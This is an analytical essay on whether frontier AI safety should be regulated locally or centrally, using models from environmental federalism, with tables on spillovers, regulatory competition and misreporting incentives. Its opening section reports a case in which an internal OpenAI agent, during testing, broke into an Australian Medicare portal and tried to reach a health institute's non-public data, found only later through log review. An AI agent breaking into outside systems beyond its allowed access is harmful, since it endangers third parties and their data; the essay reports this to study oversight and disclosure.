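OpenAI found the breach only when it reviewed billions of past agent runs, after its agents had attacked another technology company in July. Its security team had recorded the Medicare incident by 12 August, but the company did not tell Services Australia until 10 September, when it emailed an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Agency staff first saw the email about 36 hours later, and they confirmed the flaw on 15 September with help from specialists who test systems by attacking them. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived.

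The Australians learned of the breach almost twelve weeks after it happened and at least four weeks after the developer did. The agency that ran the portal heard before the national bodies responsible for AI and cyber security, but none of them had detected the breach themselves. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the breach might never have come to light without the company's email.

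Services Australia could have known the local part of this risk, since it ran the dated portal and could have tested it at any time. Yet it learned about the security flaw from a company across the Pacific. The government then used its knowledge of its own systems, and the responsible minister asked for the data to be moved to a better protected platform.

A survey of how Australians use AI would not have helped either. The agent was an internal version without the usual safeguards of a public model, and OpenAI had not released it anywhere. Deployment risk, as defined for the hospital case, assumes that someone is using the model in the place concerned. In this case, the harm reached Australia from an experiment in another country, and only the developer knew it was taking place.

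Even the developer had to search its own records to find out what was in them. By October OpenAI was spending more than US$500,000 a day to have its models search about 50 petabytes of data for similar incidents, according to Information Age, and it had notified more than 100 organisations. A regulator that obtained the same logs would need comparable resources to search them. The Australian government's first account was incomplete too. In September the deputy prime minister described the agent's dealings with three other government sites, including the health institute's, as entirely normal, but documents released in November describe the agent's failed attempt to access the institute's non-public data.

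Much of the delay was avoidable. Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during testing, which let it alert the state of New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. He also said the company should have told those affected earlier, even with partial information, and that it would support mandatory reporting, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*.

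The Australian review made 18 recommendations in November, and the government accepted them all. The third asks the government only to "consider" mandatory reporting within a time limit, according to Bot Mutiny, which makes it weaker than some headlines implied. Ministers went further by announcing a new regulator that could penalise companies for failing to report cyber incidents rapidly, Information Age reports. This would give Australia faster access to what developers know, but no duty on OpenAI can ensure that Australian agencies find the weak points in their own systems.

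The case involves one intrusion that did little damage, and victims easily miss intrusions, so the case doesn't show that local authorities always learn late. If a model suggests a wrong dose, a nurse or doctor in the hospital may well notice before anyone at the developer does.

### Whether local authority produces local knowledge

Services Australia's position matches a general objection that the philosopher of law Michael Da Silva has raised against the usual defence of federalism. In *The Epistemic Case for Federalism*, Da Silva (2025) examines arguments that decentralised government makes better decisions because it has better information. He accepts that local people often know useful things, such as which back roads drivers would take to avoid a new toll. But he argues that decentralisation doesn't guarantee that anyone will produce such knowledge or process it properly, and that it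 can leave knowledge from elsewhere unused.

His objection depends on what he calls competence, the ability to process relevant information and so bring about good outcomes. An argument from local knowledge has to show who knows the relevant facts and how those facts lead that person, or someone else, to a better decision. A nurse in one of A's hospitals may have noticed that the model confuses two drug names, but this can improve A's safety standard only if the regulator hears of it and has someone who can tell a rare slip from a systematic fault.

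Da Silva also distinguishes knowledge of local circumstances from knowledge of local values. In the case of AI, the age of the hospital software is a local circumstance that an inspector from anywhere could establish. A's own government has a better claim to judge how long patients in A would wait for a useful tool to avoid a small risk, because that depends on their values. This claim is weaker when the danger extends beyond A, and Da Silva notes that local preferences may not matter in areas of high importance, such as nuclear policy.

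Central bodies face the same objection. The automatic judge in the language tests had access to every answer and still misjudged many of them, and the Canadian institute found that a correctly translated test could measure the wrong thing. A central office could collect reports from every hospital in the country and fail to understand them. Da Silva's argument therefore removes a presumption in favour of local standards, but doesn't by itself support central ones. It leaves open the practical question of who has the staff and the habit of investigating.

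Da Silva makes a further argument against federalism in particular. In a federation, each level has the final say over some subjects, whereas under devolution a central government lends powers that it can take back. Da Silva argues that where decentralisation improves decisions, devolution can provide the same benefit and makes mistakes easier to correct. He concludes that any good justification for federalism probably rests on other grounds. For AI, this would suggest letting local regulators set rules while the centre keeps the power to step in if they carry out no inspections. But the argument assumes that the centre would recognise a badly informed local regulator, which is hard if the centre doesn't know local conditions itself.

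Knowledge can also move between levels, which changes the comparison between local choice and a uniform standard. The simple model from the previous section can show how, although applying it here is an inference. Suppose again that the best standards are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and that local bias is 0.1. Each local regulator knows its own hospitals perfectly but misjudges the AI model, with a typical error of 0.3. Its average loss is 0.1² + 0.3², or 0.10. A centre that understands the AI model but knows only average local conditions has an average loss of 0.083, so the uniform standard is slightly better.

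Now suppose the centre publishes its test results, and this cuts the regulators' typical error about the model to 0.1. The loss from local choice falls to 0.02, about a quarter of the loss from the uniform standard. Good central testing can therefore strengthen the case for local standards, if local regulators receive and understand the results. Sending one set of results to fifty regulators is also much easier than sending fifty surveys of local hospitals to the centre, and local regulators might not report truthfully.

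The centre can't publish some of its results, because explaining exactly how a model helps with a weapon would help people who want to build one. Local regulators then have to trust the centre's conclusions without seeing the evidence, and their own estimates stay poor. Harm from such weapons also crosses borders most easily, so secrecy and spillovers are both reasons for a common standard for this type of risk.

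The table lists who is likely to be best informed about each type of risk. Even the best-informed party may know very little, as the Medicare case shows.

| Type of risk | Best informed | What they may lack | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model helps someone build a weapon | The developer, and a national institute with access to secret expertise | Knowledge of how refusals fail in less common languages | Mostly inference |
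| Thieves copy the model weights | The developer | Intelligence about who is planning a theft | Inference |
| Safeguards fail in one language | Native speakers who work with a testing institute | Access to the developer's training methods | Joint language tests |
| An agent breaks into outside systems during a developer's own tests | The developer, once it checks its logs | Knowledge of what the affected systems do and who relies on them | Medicare case |
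| An attacker exploits old software | The system's operator for what it runs; outside researchers for flaws in common software | The operator may never have tested its system; researchers may not know who runs the software | Medicare case and the website repairs of October 2026 |
| Fraud that imitates local institutions | Local or national authorities | Knowledge of what the newest models can do | Kenya's tasks, and inference |
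| A model suggests a wrong dose | The hospital, then the local or medical regulator | Knowledge of whether the same fault occurs elsewhere | Inference |

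## Harm and competition across borders

The size and direction of local bias depend on who suffers the harm a rule prevents and who pays for the rule, though we have so far treated the bias as a fixed number.

Local rules are too lax when some of the harm falls on people elsewhere, as with B's developer and A's hospitals. Research on pollution suggests that governments do behave this way. *Heterogeneous Harm vs. Spatial Spillovers* (Banzhaf and Chupp, 2010) cites one study in which large American polluters tended to be in counties on a state border. Another found that countries with more decentralised governments had more regional pollution but no more local pollution. Banzhaf and Chupp's VoxEU column adds that international rivers are dirtier than domestic ones.

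Regulators also make rules too lax because they want to attract or keep developers. If a strict rule drives a laboratory and its thousand jobs from B to A, B's regulator will count all thousand jobs as lost because of the rule, even though A and B together have lost none.

Local rules can become too strict when outside firms bear the compliance costs. The legal scholar Richard Revesz (1997), in *Federalism and Environmental Regulation*, describes a state that regulates a factory whose shareholders live elsewhere. Residents get cleaner air while the shareholders pay for it, so the state has an incentive to regulate too strictly. Revesz adds that competition between states removes this incentive if the factory can move. An AI developer can move its offices, but it would still be subject to a rule that covers everyone who sells to a jurisdiction's hospitals, which makes such a rule harder to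 escape.

A small extension of the earlier model shows how these pressures combine, though this is again an inference. Suppose that as strictness (s) rises from 0 to 1, the harm prevented by each added step falls steadily from a maximum to nothing, while the cost of each step rises steadily from nothing to the same maximum. The two are equal at s = 0.5, which is the best standard for everyone taken together. A local regulator counts only a share h of the prevented harm and a share c of the cost, so it stops where h(1 − s) = cs, which gives s = h/(h + c).

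| Situation | h | c | Standard chosen | Local bias b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer is at home and three quarters of the harm falls elsewhere | 0.25 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| All the harm is at home, but the regulator fears losing jobs to a neighbour | 1 | 1.5 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| All the harm is at home and outside firms bear three quarters of the cost | 1 | 0.25 | 0.80 | −0.30 |
| Half the harm and half the cost fall elsewhere | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 |

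A large spillover therefore need not cause bias if outsiders bear the same share of the cost as of the harm. Under the model, bias also seems to differ between jurisdictions. California, where several frontier developers are based, has reasons to be too lax about risks to people elsewhere, while a country with many users and no developers has reasons to be too strict. A uniform standard corrects both errors, but a common minimum corrects only laxity. Correcting excessive strictness would require a maximum standard.

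### Which harms cross borders

AI harm can cross a border through remote access, copied weights or a cyberattack. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can serve customers almost anywhere, so the safeguards its home regulator accepts also determine what an attacker abroad can do with the model. Copied weights are harder to control. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) notes that it is trivially easy to move models between jurisdictions, even when those jurisdictions have different laws on training or using them, and that open-weight models make the problem worse because anyone can download them. Once someone in one jurisdiction has published the weights, a rule in another restrains only the people there who obey it.

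In a cyberattack, the model, the attacker and the victim can be in three different jurisdictions. The attack may not need a human attacker. In the Medicare breach, the agent that broke in was part of an OpenAI experiment.

Even an Australian regulator with perfect knowledge of local conditions would have had little power over an experiment in another country. Rules on how hospitals or other customers use a model would not have applied to the experiment either.

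An attack can also spread through shared software. If an agent in B corrupts a program that hospitals in A and many other places then install, this supply-chain attack could cause harm in every country where people use the program.

Other harms, such as a wrong dose in one of A's hospitals, occur only where the AI is used. A's regulator can inspect the hospital or forbid the tool, and if it does neither, B's patients are no worse off.

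A central rule can fail to separate harm that crosses borders from harm that stays local. Revesz (1996) shows this with air pollution in *Federalism and Interstate Environmental Externalities*. The Clean Air Act limits how dirty the air may be within each American state. A state can meet the limit by letting its factories build tall chimneys near the border, so that the smoke comes down in the next state. The limit also restricts pollution that never leaves the state. By analogy, a central AI rule that counted only injuries inside each jurisdiction would restrict hospitals in A but do little about a developer in B whose victims live elsewhere.

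### How companies respond to a local rule

A regulator's choice also depends on how companies will respond. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, in *AI regulation* (2025), treat regulation as a game in which governments and companies move in turn. A government decides whether to regulate. If it does, each company decides whether to comply with the rule or evade it. The government can then tolerate evasion or step up enforcement, for example by applying its law to conduct abroad that has effects at home. A company can respond by leaving the market.

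Lancieri and colleagues describe four possible outcomes in a single jurisdiction. The jurisdiction may not regulate, because the harm seems small, enforcement costs too much or companies have captured the regulator. Companies may comply and adapt their products. Some may comply while others evade the rules, so unsafe products stay on the market and honest companies lose business. Companies may also withdraw from the jurisdiction.

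Suppose A requires tests in its own language, and sales in A are worth $10 million a year to a developer. If the tests cost $4 million and the expected penalty for evading them is $6 million, the developer complies. If A has few inspectors and the expected penalty is only $2 million, the developer evades the tests. If the tests and the expected penalty would each cost more than $10 million, the developer leaves A. A therefore has to consider its enforcement powers and the size of its market when it chooses a standard.

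Regulators are also less tempted to impose rules that burden outsiders when developers can withdraw. If a developer leaves A, patients there lose the tool, so A bears part of the burden. A large market can be stricter because fewer companies can afford to leave it.

When several countries regulate at once, the same authors expect one of four results. Governments can tolerate one another's different rules or agree on common ones. Companies can adopt the strictest large market's rule everywhere, as Apple did when it switched its phones to USB-C worldwide after the EU required it. This is known as the Brussels effect. Finally, rules can diverge so far that companies build separate products or abandon some markets. The authors think governments will mostly keep their own rules on matters such as computing infrastructure and training data, and cooperate only where the benefit is clear.

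### What companies have done so far

The best evidence on withdrawal comes from *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. It covers 375 large language models released between June 2018 and May 2026, according to Euronews (2026). Companies delayed or withheld 11% of them in the EU and 7% in the United Kingdom, relative to the United States. Rates varied widely between companies, and the GovAI study puts Meta's highest overall, at about 26% in the EU and 15% in the UK.

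However, safety rules explain little of this. Figueiredo (2026) reports that the EU's data protection law accounted for most of the regulatory delays, and that the researchers found no strong evidence that the AI Act caused delays but warned that enforcing it could create barriers later. The study could hardly have detected the effect of enforcement, because its data end in May 2026 and the Commission could not fine providers of general-purpose models until August.

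Delays also became less common. In the first five months of 2026, GovAI found no publicly released model that a company had delayed or withheld from the EU and the UK, although companies released several models only to selected organisations. GovAI suggests that companies had built up their compliance departments and that regulators had clarified how data protection law applies.

A company can also delay a product to put pressure on a government. CEPA, a think tank, reports that Google, Apple and Meta postponed AI products in Europe and said they were being prudent, while many European policymakers suspected them of making a political point. The effect on patients or other users is the same whatever the motive, but a delay meant as pressure is weaker evidence of the burden the rule imposes.

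In a survey reported in Semafor's *Europe’s AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds*, a third of developers at small European technology companies had removed or downgraded features to comply with requirements, mostly because of data handling and safety checks, while 60% had not. The removed features may have been dangerous or useful, so these figures don't show whether the rules were too strict.

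There is much less evidence that developers relocate their laboratories to escape safety rules. Within the EU, the concern is that they might choose whichever national authority suits them best. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) predicts, based on experience in other industries, that companies will exploit differences between sandboxes, which are national programmes for testing AI under a regulator's supervision. It predicts that some sandboxes will attract far more companies than others, for instance because they are easier to get through.

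Governments have already loosened rules under commercial pressure. In May 2026, EU legislators agreed to postpone their restrictions on high-risk uses of AI by more than a year. The Week's *Why the EU is rolling back AI restrictions* reports that the heads of companies including Airbus, ASML and Mistral AI had warned about falling behind in a global race, and that the United States had pressed the EU over its technology laws. EU officials said they were changing only the timing, because companies lacked the technical standards needed to comply.

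Even delaying a rule can have lasting effects. Soares (2026), in *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, explains that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems generally don't apply to systems already on the market before the deadline, unless they later change significantly. Companies therefore have a reason to launch their riskiest systems before the new deadline. The requirements cover uses such as hiring and border control, so the delay is only indirect evidence about standards for frontier models.

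### Whether competition must lower standards

Advocates of central rules often fear a race to the bottom. Suppose jurisdictions A and B both want a developer's new laboratory. They would be better off if both kept their rules strict, but each can improve its chances by loosening its own. If both do so, they end up with weak rules and no advantage over each other.

Revesz argues that competition between states need not be harmful. He compares states to sellers whose product is the right to operate on their territory. Competition between ordinary sellers is usually good for society, so anyone who thinks competition between states is harmful should explain why states are different.

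He relies mainly on a model that Oates and the economist Robert Schwab published in 1988. In the model, states compete for investment, which can move freely between them, while workers do not move. More investment raises wages but brings pollution. Each state loosens its environmental standard until the last unit of pollution raises wages by as much as it harms residents. It also sets taxes on investment just high enough to pay for the public services that investors use. Under these conditions, competition leads every state to the best standard.

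Revesz accepts that under other conditions states can set the wrong standard. If a state earns a surplus from taxing investors, it will make its standard too loose in order to attract more of them. If it undercharges them, perhaps because politicians like to announce new factories, it will make the standard too strict in order to limit its losses. In another model he cites, where firms become more efficient as they grow and competition is imperfect, states can err in either direction. He concludes that a race to the bottom is not a general argument for federal minimum standards, since federal maximums could be just as necessary.

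He also argues that central rules may only shift competition between states to other areas of policy. Suppose one state attracts firms with lax environmental rules and another with lax worker-safety rules. If the federal government imposes strict environmental rules on both, the first state may weaken worker safety to keep its firms. By the same logic, a common AI safety standard could lead states to compete through privacy law, tax breaks or cheap electricity for data centres. A central government could stop this only by controlling all regulation and taxation, which would leave little of federalism.

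The best reply for frontier AI is that the Oates and Schwab model leaves out pollution that crosses borders. In that model, a state that weakens its rules harms its own residents and takes the harm into account. If B weakens its security rules for AI models to attract a laboratory, many of the people it endangers live elsewhere. Revesz himself calls cross-border harm an "analytically unimpeachable" reason for federal action where states can't bargain with one another. His objection is therefore strongest for local harms, such as a wrong dose.

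A similar reply applies if states compete through taxes instead of safety, though this is an inference. Tax breaks for a laboratory mainly cost the residents of the state that grants them, who can vote against the government, whereas weak safeguards against hacking can harm people anywhere. Moving competition from safety to taxes could therefore be an improvement, even if states competed as hard as before.

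American states took on more responsibility in the 1980s without a general slide in standards, which seems to favour Revesz. But Banzhaf and Chupp suggest this may have been because federal limits were already so lax that many states had no reason to set weaker ones, even for their own residents. If so, the episode shows little about what states would do without federal limits.

Competition between countries may be more intense because governments also care about military and technological power. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) argues that many governments now treat safety rules as a handicap in a race. In 2025, for instance, the US Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, and supporters warned that the country would otherwise lose to China. Abiri thinks a lead is worth less than these governments believe because it doesn't last. He notes that the performance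 gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months. If he is right, governments gain little by loosening their rules, but they may do so anyway as long as they believe they are in a race.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models some of the same incentives among AI companies. It assumes that each laboratory bears only part of the danger its speed creates and gains commercially from finishing first. In the main example, three competing laboratories go through a period of rapid progress in 18 months, with a 75% probability of catastrophe. Under a common rule, the same period would take 69 months and the probability would be about 4%. Removing the contest for first place, before making each laboratory take all the danger into account, closes over 90% of the gap between those probabilities. Averaged over both orders of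 making these two changes, removing the contest accounts for 65% of the gap.

If governments resemble these laboratories, which is a large inference, rivalry may loosen safety rules more than indifference to foreign victims does. But Gan took the 75% from another group's scenario and set the strength of the contest so that the laboratories would race. The model explains how a race could work but is not evidence that one is happening.

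### The measured case of American air pollution

Banzhaf and Chupp estimated how much would be lost under state control of sulphur dioxide from American power stations, and how much under one national policy. They combined a simulation of the electricity industry with a model of how the pollution travels on the wind and affects health. They used these to calculate the cost of cutting pollution in each of 45 states and the value of the cuts to that state and to the whole country.

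They then compared three ways of pricing each ton of pollution. Under the ideal policy, power stations in each state pay for all the harm that a ton causes anywhere in the country. Under state control, each state charges only for the harm to its own residents. Under the best uniform policy, power stations everywhere pay the single price that works best for the country as a whole.

| Policy | Annual net benefit compared with no controls | Loss compared with the ideal policy |
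|---|---|---|
| Ideal price in each state | $59.7 billion | None |
| Each state acting alone | $40.9 billion | 31.5% |
| Best uniform price, $3,912 a ton | $59.6 billion | 0.2% |

The uniform price does this well even though the ideal price ranges from $1,091 a ton in Maine to $6,199 in California. Under the uniform price, power stations in Maine pay more than three and a half times what they should.

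One reason is that, on average, only 16% of the benefit of cutting pollution stays in the state that makes the cut. States acting alone therefore set prices that are on average $2,592 too low, while the uniform price misses the ideal by only $1,092. States vary widely, however. California keeps 80% of the benefit and would cut almost exactly the ideal amount on its own, while North Dakota would charge $19 a ton.

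The rest of the uniform price's advantage comes from how steeply costs rise. Power stations can remove much of their pollution cheaply, but the last few tons are expensive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a power station removes 80% of its pollution when the price on pollution is $1,000 a ton, 95% at $3,000 and 97% at $5,000. If the ideal price is $3,000, setting it $2,000 too high changes the share removed by two percentage points, while setting it $2,000 too low changes the share by fifteen. The loss is roughly half the error in price times the error in quantity, so the low price does about seven and a half times as much damage. State prices are always too low, whereas the uniform price is sometimes too high and sometimes too low, and is mostly in the range where errors do little damage.

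Some further results favour central control even more. For nitrogen oxides, another pollutant from power stations, states acting alone lose 76.2% of the achievable benefit and the best uniform policy loses 2.3%. When the researchers gave more weight to health in richer states, state control did slightly worse. The ideal prices differed more, which on its own would favour state control, but the spillovers also grew because pollution tends to blow from poorer states to richer ones.

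These percentages can't be applied to frontier AI. The result depends heavily on the 16%, and no one has measured the equivalent for AI. The share of harm that stays at home is probably close to 100% for a wrong dose and very small for stolen model weights. The uniform price is also the one a well-informed and well-meaning government would choose, but Banzhaf and Chupp note that the federal government had not adopted it. Permits to emit a ton of sulphur dioxide had sold for $100 to $1,600 in the years before they wrote.

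Under a uniform price, each power station decides how much to clean up, so stations with high costs do less. An AI safety standard, by contrast, usually requires everyone to take the same measures. With a requirement, the same pattern of costs makes it better to err on the lax side. In the invented example, requiring a cut of 97% instead of the ideal 95% wastes about $20 for every ton the station originally emitted, because the extra tons are so expensive to remove, while requiring 93% loses less than $3. If the last safety tests are also much more expensive than the first, a mandatory standard that is slightly too strict could do more damage than one that is slightly too lax.

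### When laxity costs more than strictness

The argument for a strict AI standard therefore has to rest on the harm it prevents. The earlier model tried only one case of unequal harm, in which a standard that is too lax does four times as much harm as one that is too strict by the same amount. More generally, suppose it does r times as much. If the best local standards are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the best uniform standard s satisfies s² = r(1 − s)², so s = √r/(1 + √r). Local choice and the uniform standard do equally well when the lax bias is 1/(√3(1 + √r)).

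| Cost of laxity relative to strictness, r | Best uniform standard | Break-even lax bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.19 |
| 25 | 0.83 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.91 | 0.05 |

With a lax bias of 0.1, the average loss under local choice is about an eighth of the loss under the uniform standard when excessive laxity and excessive strictness are weighted equally. If laxity is weighted a hundred times as heavily, the average loss is 1.00 under local choice and 0.28 under the uniform standard. But the uniform standard burdens the safest places more. Hospital system B, whose best standard is 0.2, must meet 0.91 and has a loss of 0.50, while A has a loss of only 0.01.

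Averages may also understate the danger, because a single lax jurisdiction can be enough for a catastrophe. Suppose fifty regulators all aim for the right standard of 0.8, but make random errors of about 0.1. Their average will be about right, but the laxest standard will typically be near 0.58. If a developer can release a dangerous model from that jurisdiction, the other forty-nine standards don't protect anyone from it.

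This argument depends on the value of r, which nobody knows. Gan also considers a case where the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, and he describes his figures as a scenario, not an estimate. An r of 100 is equally hypothetical. A legislator who thinks catastrophe very unlikely could reasonably use an r near 1, and would then find local choice better in many cases.

*From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) warns that overly strict and broad UK rules could deny people there the benefits of AI without much reducing global risks. This is a stronger argument against strict national rules than against a common standard, which would cover more of the sources of danger.

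A more fundamental objection is that strict rules could lead to disaster. People who want fewer rules often argue that a rival power could gain a decisive lead while the cautious country waits. Abiri rejects this because he thinks technological leads don't last and deregulation increases the danger for everyone. But if the objection is right, r could be close to 1 or even below it.

Delay doesn't always reduce technical risk either. In Gan's model, slower progress gives safety researchers more time before each new level of capability, but people also spend longer with the dangerous systems they already have. If all the danger comes from such systems being in use and arises at a constant rate, and safety knowledge grows only with time, slowing down makes catastrophe more likely. So whether a strict rule is the cautious choice depends on what it requires. Better protection of model weights,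 for example, need not delay research much.

The argument that overly lax rules do more harm than overly strict ones is also weaker for local harms. A tool that sometimes suggests a wrong dose may catch more errors than it makes. If so, patients can die because a regulator kept it out of their hospital.

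## Whether local regulators will report what they know

The centre could ask A's regulator how fragile A's hospitals are, but the regulator may distort its answer to get the rule it wants. Economists have studied this problem most closely for pollution. *Harmonisation, minimum standards and optimal international environmental policy under asymmetric information* (Ulph, 1997) presents a deliberately simple model in which states also weaken their environmental rules to help their own firms.

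### Two states with one exporter each

Each of two states has one firm. Both firms make the same product and sell all of it in other countries, so neither government has consumers at home to protect. Production causes pollution, and a firm can clean up some of it, but each further unit costs more to remove than the one before. The rest harms only the firm's own state. The governments first set their emission limits, and the firms then choose how much to produce.

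A strict pollution limit raises a firm's costs, so it produces less and its rival takes some of its sales. Each government is therefore tempted to relax its limit to win market share, which economists call environmental dumping. When both governments do this, pollution rises in both states and the extra output lowers the price both firms receive.

The states differ only in their damage costs, the harm that a given amount of pollution does. These are either high or low. Each state knows its own, while the federal government knows only how likely each value is. *Political Institutions and the Design of Environmental Policy in a Federal System* (Ulph, 1998) concedes that the science of pollution may be public. But damage costs also depend on how much residents would give up for a cleaner environment, which a state government is more likely to know than the federal government.

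Johal (2002), in *Political Economy Models of Trade and the Environment in a Federal System*, a thesis whose main chapters Johal wrote with Ulph, gives formulas for a special case. With some invented numbers, they let us follow the model step by step. Let the price of the product be 100 minus the two firms' total output. A firm that produces q units and may emit e must clean up the difference, at a cost of (q − e)²/2. The remaining pollution does damage of de²/2, where d is the state's damage cost. If the other state's limit is e′, the firm produces

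q = (200 + 3e − e′)/8,

and the state's payoff, which is its firm's profit minus the damage, is

1.5q² − (1 + d)e²/2.

Suppose d is 0.5 in a low-damage state and 1.5 in a high-damage state, with each value equally likely. If the states set their own limits without knowing each other's damage costs, both are far too lax. A low-damage state allows 23.7 units of pollution and a high-damage state allows 12.3, whereas a federal government that knew one state had low damage and the other high would set limits of 16.3 and 7.0.

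### Why a high-damage state would claim low damage

Suppose the federal government asks both states for their damage costs, believes the answers and sets the limits that are best for the two together. It wants most production to be where pollution does less harm, so it gives a high-damage state a strict limit, which leaves the firm there with few sales and low profits. If that state claims low damage, it gets a looser limit. The table shows the payoff to a high-damage state from each report.

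| The other state reports | Payoff from reporting high (limit) | Payoff from reporting low (limit) |
|---|---|---|
| High damage | 1,014 (8.1) | 1,040 (16.3) |
| Low damage | 921 (7.0) | 969 (14.3) |

A high-damage state gains by claiming low damage, whatever the other state reports, and the average gain is about 4%. Lying brings it more pollution, but for that state the extra profit outweighs the extra damage. A low-damage state has no reason to lie in this example, because claiming high damage would bring it a stricter limit and reduce its sales.

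The federal government can remove local regulators' incentive to lie by changing the limits it attaches to each pair of reports. It must announce these limits before it hears the reports and keep to them afterwards.

| Reports | Limits if the centre knew the damage costs | Limits that make honesty pay |
|---|---|---|
| Both high | 8.1 each | 8.1 each |
| Both low | 14.3 each | 16.5 each |
| One low, one high | 16.3 for low, 7.0 for high | 15.1 for low, 8.6 for high |

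When one state reports low damage and the other high, the federal government sets their limits closer together, shrinking the gap from 9.3 units to 6.5. The honest high-damage state gets a larger share of the market than before, and a state that lies gains less. The government only needs to narrow the gap until a state no longer gains by lying.

When both states report low damage, the limits become laxer than the federal government would like. This discourages a high-damage state from lying, because the extra pollution would harm it badly, while a low-damage state would suffer little. If both report high damage, the limits stay at their ideal level because no state gains by falsely claiming high damage. With the new limits, a high-damage state expects a payoff of 981 from either report, so it loses nothing by telling the truth.

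Ulph reaches the same conclusion for the general model. Private information makes the best standards for different states more alike, but this "falls well short of harmonisation". Johal adds that if damage costs differ by a lot, the federal government may not need to adjust the limits at all, because the looser limit would allow so much harmful pollution that a high-damage state would not want it.

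### How the three regimes compare

Sturm and Ulph (2002), in *Environment and trade*, summarise a comparison of state choice, a uniform federal rule and federal rules designed to reward honesty. The rules that reward honesty are always best. A uniform rule is worse than state choice if damage costs vary more than moderately.

The invented example can show both results. The first column of payoffs below uses the same damage costs as before, while the second keeps low damage at 0.5 but sets high damage at 5.5. The uniform rule is the best single limit for a federal government that knows only the average.

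| Regime | Average payoff per state, damage costs 0.5 and 1.5 | Average payoff per state, damage costs 0.5 and 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| State choice | 1,008 | 997 |
| Uniform federal rule | 1,034 | 984 |
| Designed federal rules | 1,043 | 1,024 |
| Federal government that knows the damage costs | 1,044 | 1,024 |

In the first case, well-designed federal rules do only about one and a half points worse than a federal government with full knowledge could do. A uniform rule does ten points worse, and letting states choose does 37 points worse. In the second case, the high-damage state has no reason to lie, so the well-designed rules do as well as full knowledge would.

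The designed rules are never worse than the other two regimes because the federal government can use them to copy either one. It could ignore the reports and set one limit, which would be the uniform rule. It could also promise each state the limit that the state would have chosen for itself, so no state would have a reason to lie. It would choose a different rule only if that rule did at least as well.

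The uniform rule and state choice are closer in performance than Sturm and Ulph's summary suggests. In the first column, the uniform rule does much better, even though high damage is three times low damage. When the average damage cost is 1, the uniform rule does better in this example however far apart the two values are. When the average is 3, the two regimes do about equally well if the values are 1 and 5, and state choice does better if they are further apart. Which regime is better therefore depends on how serious the damage is on average, as well as how much it varies.

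A state that would lose from a uniform rule may also refuse it. Ulph assumes that either state can veto a reform that leaves it worse off than when each state sets its own limit. In a special case of his model, a 50% difference in damage costs is enough to make every uniform limit unacceptable to at least one state. If the damage costs are 0.8 and 1.2, and everyone knows this, the low-damage state gets 1,055 when states set their own limits but at most 1,047 under any common limit, because it loses the sales it wins when polluting is cheaper there. A common minimum can fail too, because the stricter state may relax its own limit when the other has to tighten.

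### How far the model carries over

The model's conclusions depend on firms competing by choosing how much to produce. If they compete on price instead, Johal explains, governments want stricter rules than are ideal, because less output raises both firms' profits. Governments also have less reason to weaken their environmental rules if they can subsidise their exporters directly. Sturm and Ulph found little evidence that states engage in environmental dumping.

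Ulph points out that the federal government would need to know a lot about market competition to design its rules. In the invented example, it knows the price formula, the cleaning costs and the exact sizes of high and low damage. A centre that knew so little about AI that it had to ask A about its hospitals would probably not know how much A's companies profit from a looser rule either.

The nearest parallel for frontier AI is, by inference, a place whose companies build products on a model and sell them elsewhere. Suppose A and B each have a company that sells hospital software, and the centre requires more safety testing where the home hospitals are more fragile. A's regulator would then be tempted to overstate how sturdy A's hospitals are so that its company could start selling sooner. The designed remedy would give A somewhat less testing than its true risk justifies, and B somewhat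 more. If A had no such company, its regulator would have no sales to protect, but it might still understate the risk to get the tool for its patients.

### What changes when harm crosses the border

*Environmental Dumping, Transboundary Pollution and Asymmetric Information* (Bigano, 1999) extended Ulph's model to include customers inside the two states and pollution that drifts between the states. Adding customers made little difference, but adding drifting pollution changed what states want to misreport.

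If some of the other state's pollution lands on A, A has a reason to exaggerate its damage, because the federal government will then be stricter with the other state. As Sturm and Ulph describe Bigano's results, a high-damage state still claims low damage when very little pollution crosses the border, and a low-damage state claims high damage when a lot does.

The two motives can cancel out. Ulph explains that the social cost of producing in a state becomes an average of the damage costs in both states, weighted by the share of the pollution that lands in each. Suppose 10% of each firm's pollution crosses the border, and state A understates its damage by 10 points. The federal government will then underestimate the social cost of production by 9 points in A and 1 point in the other state, so A's firm gains an advantage. If half the pollution crosses, the false report lowers both estimates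 by 5 points and neither firm gains on the other. In Bigano's model, states always tell the truth when pollution from both firms falls equally on both states.

In that case the ideal limits are also the same for both states, because a unit of pollution does the same total harm wherever it starts. The federal government needs the reports only to decide how strict the common limit should be. More generally, cross-border pollution makes the ideal limits more alike. Bigano found that such pollution strengthens the incentives to misreport, but also the case for letting the European Commission set limits.

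The same reasoning suggests that the centre should distrust different reports for different AI risks, though this is an inference. It should doubt reports of little danger from local risks, such as a wrong dose, when they come from places that have an AI industry. For attacks from abroad, it should doubt reports of great danger from places that have no developer, because stricter safeguards would protect those places while the burden fell elsewhere. The risk of stolen weights is closest to the case where states report honestly, because a stolen model can do harm anywhere.

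Local regulators might not report honestly even about the risk of stolen weights. In the model, each state has a firm that must meet the federal limit. But if only state B has a developer, a theft may endanger A and B equally while B alone pays for better security. B would then have a reason to understate the danger, and A would have a reason to overstate it.

### When a uniform rule limits political bias

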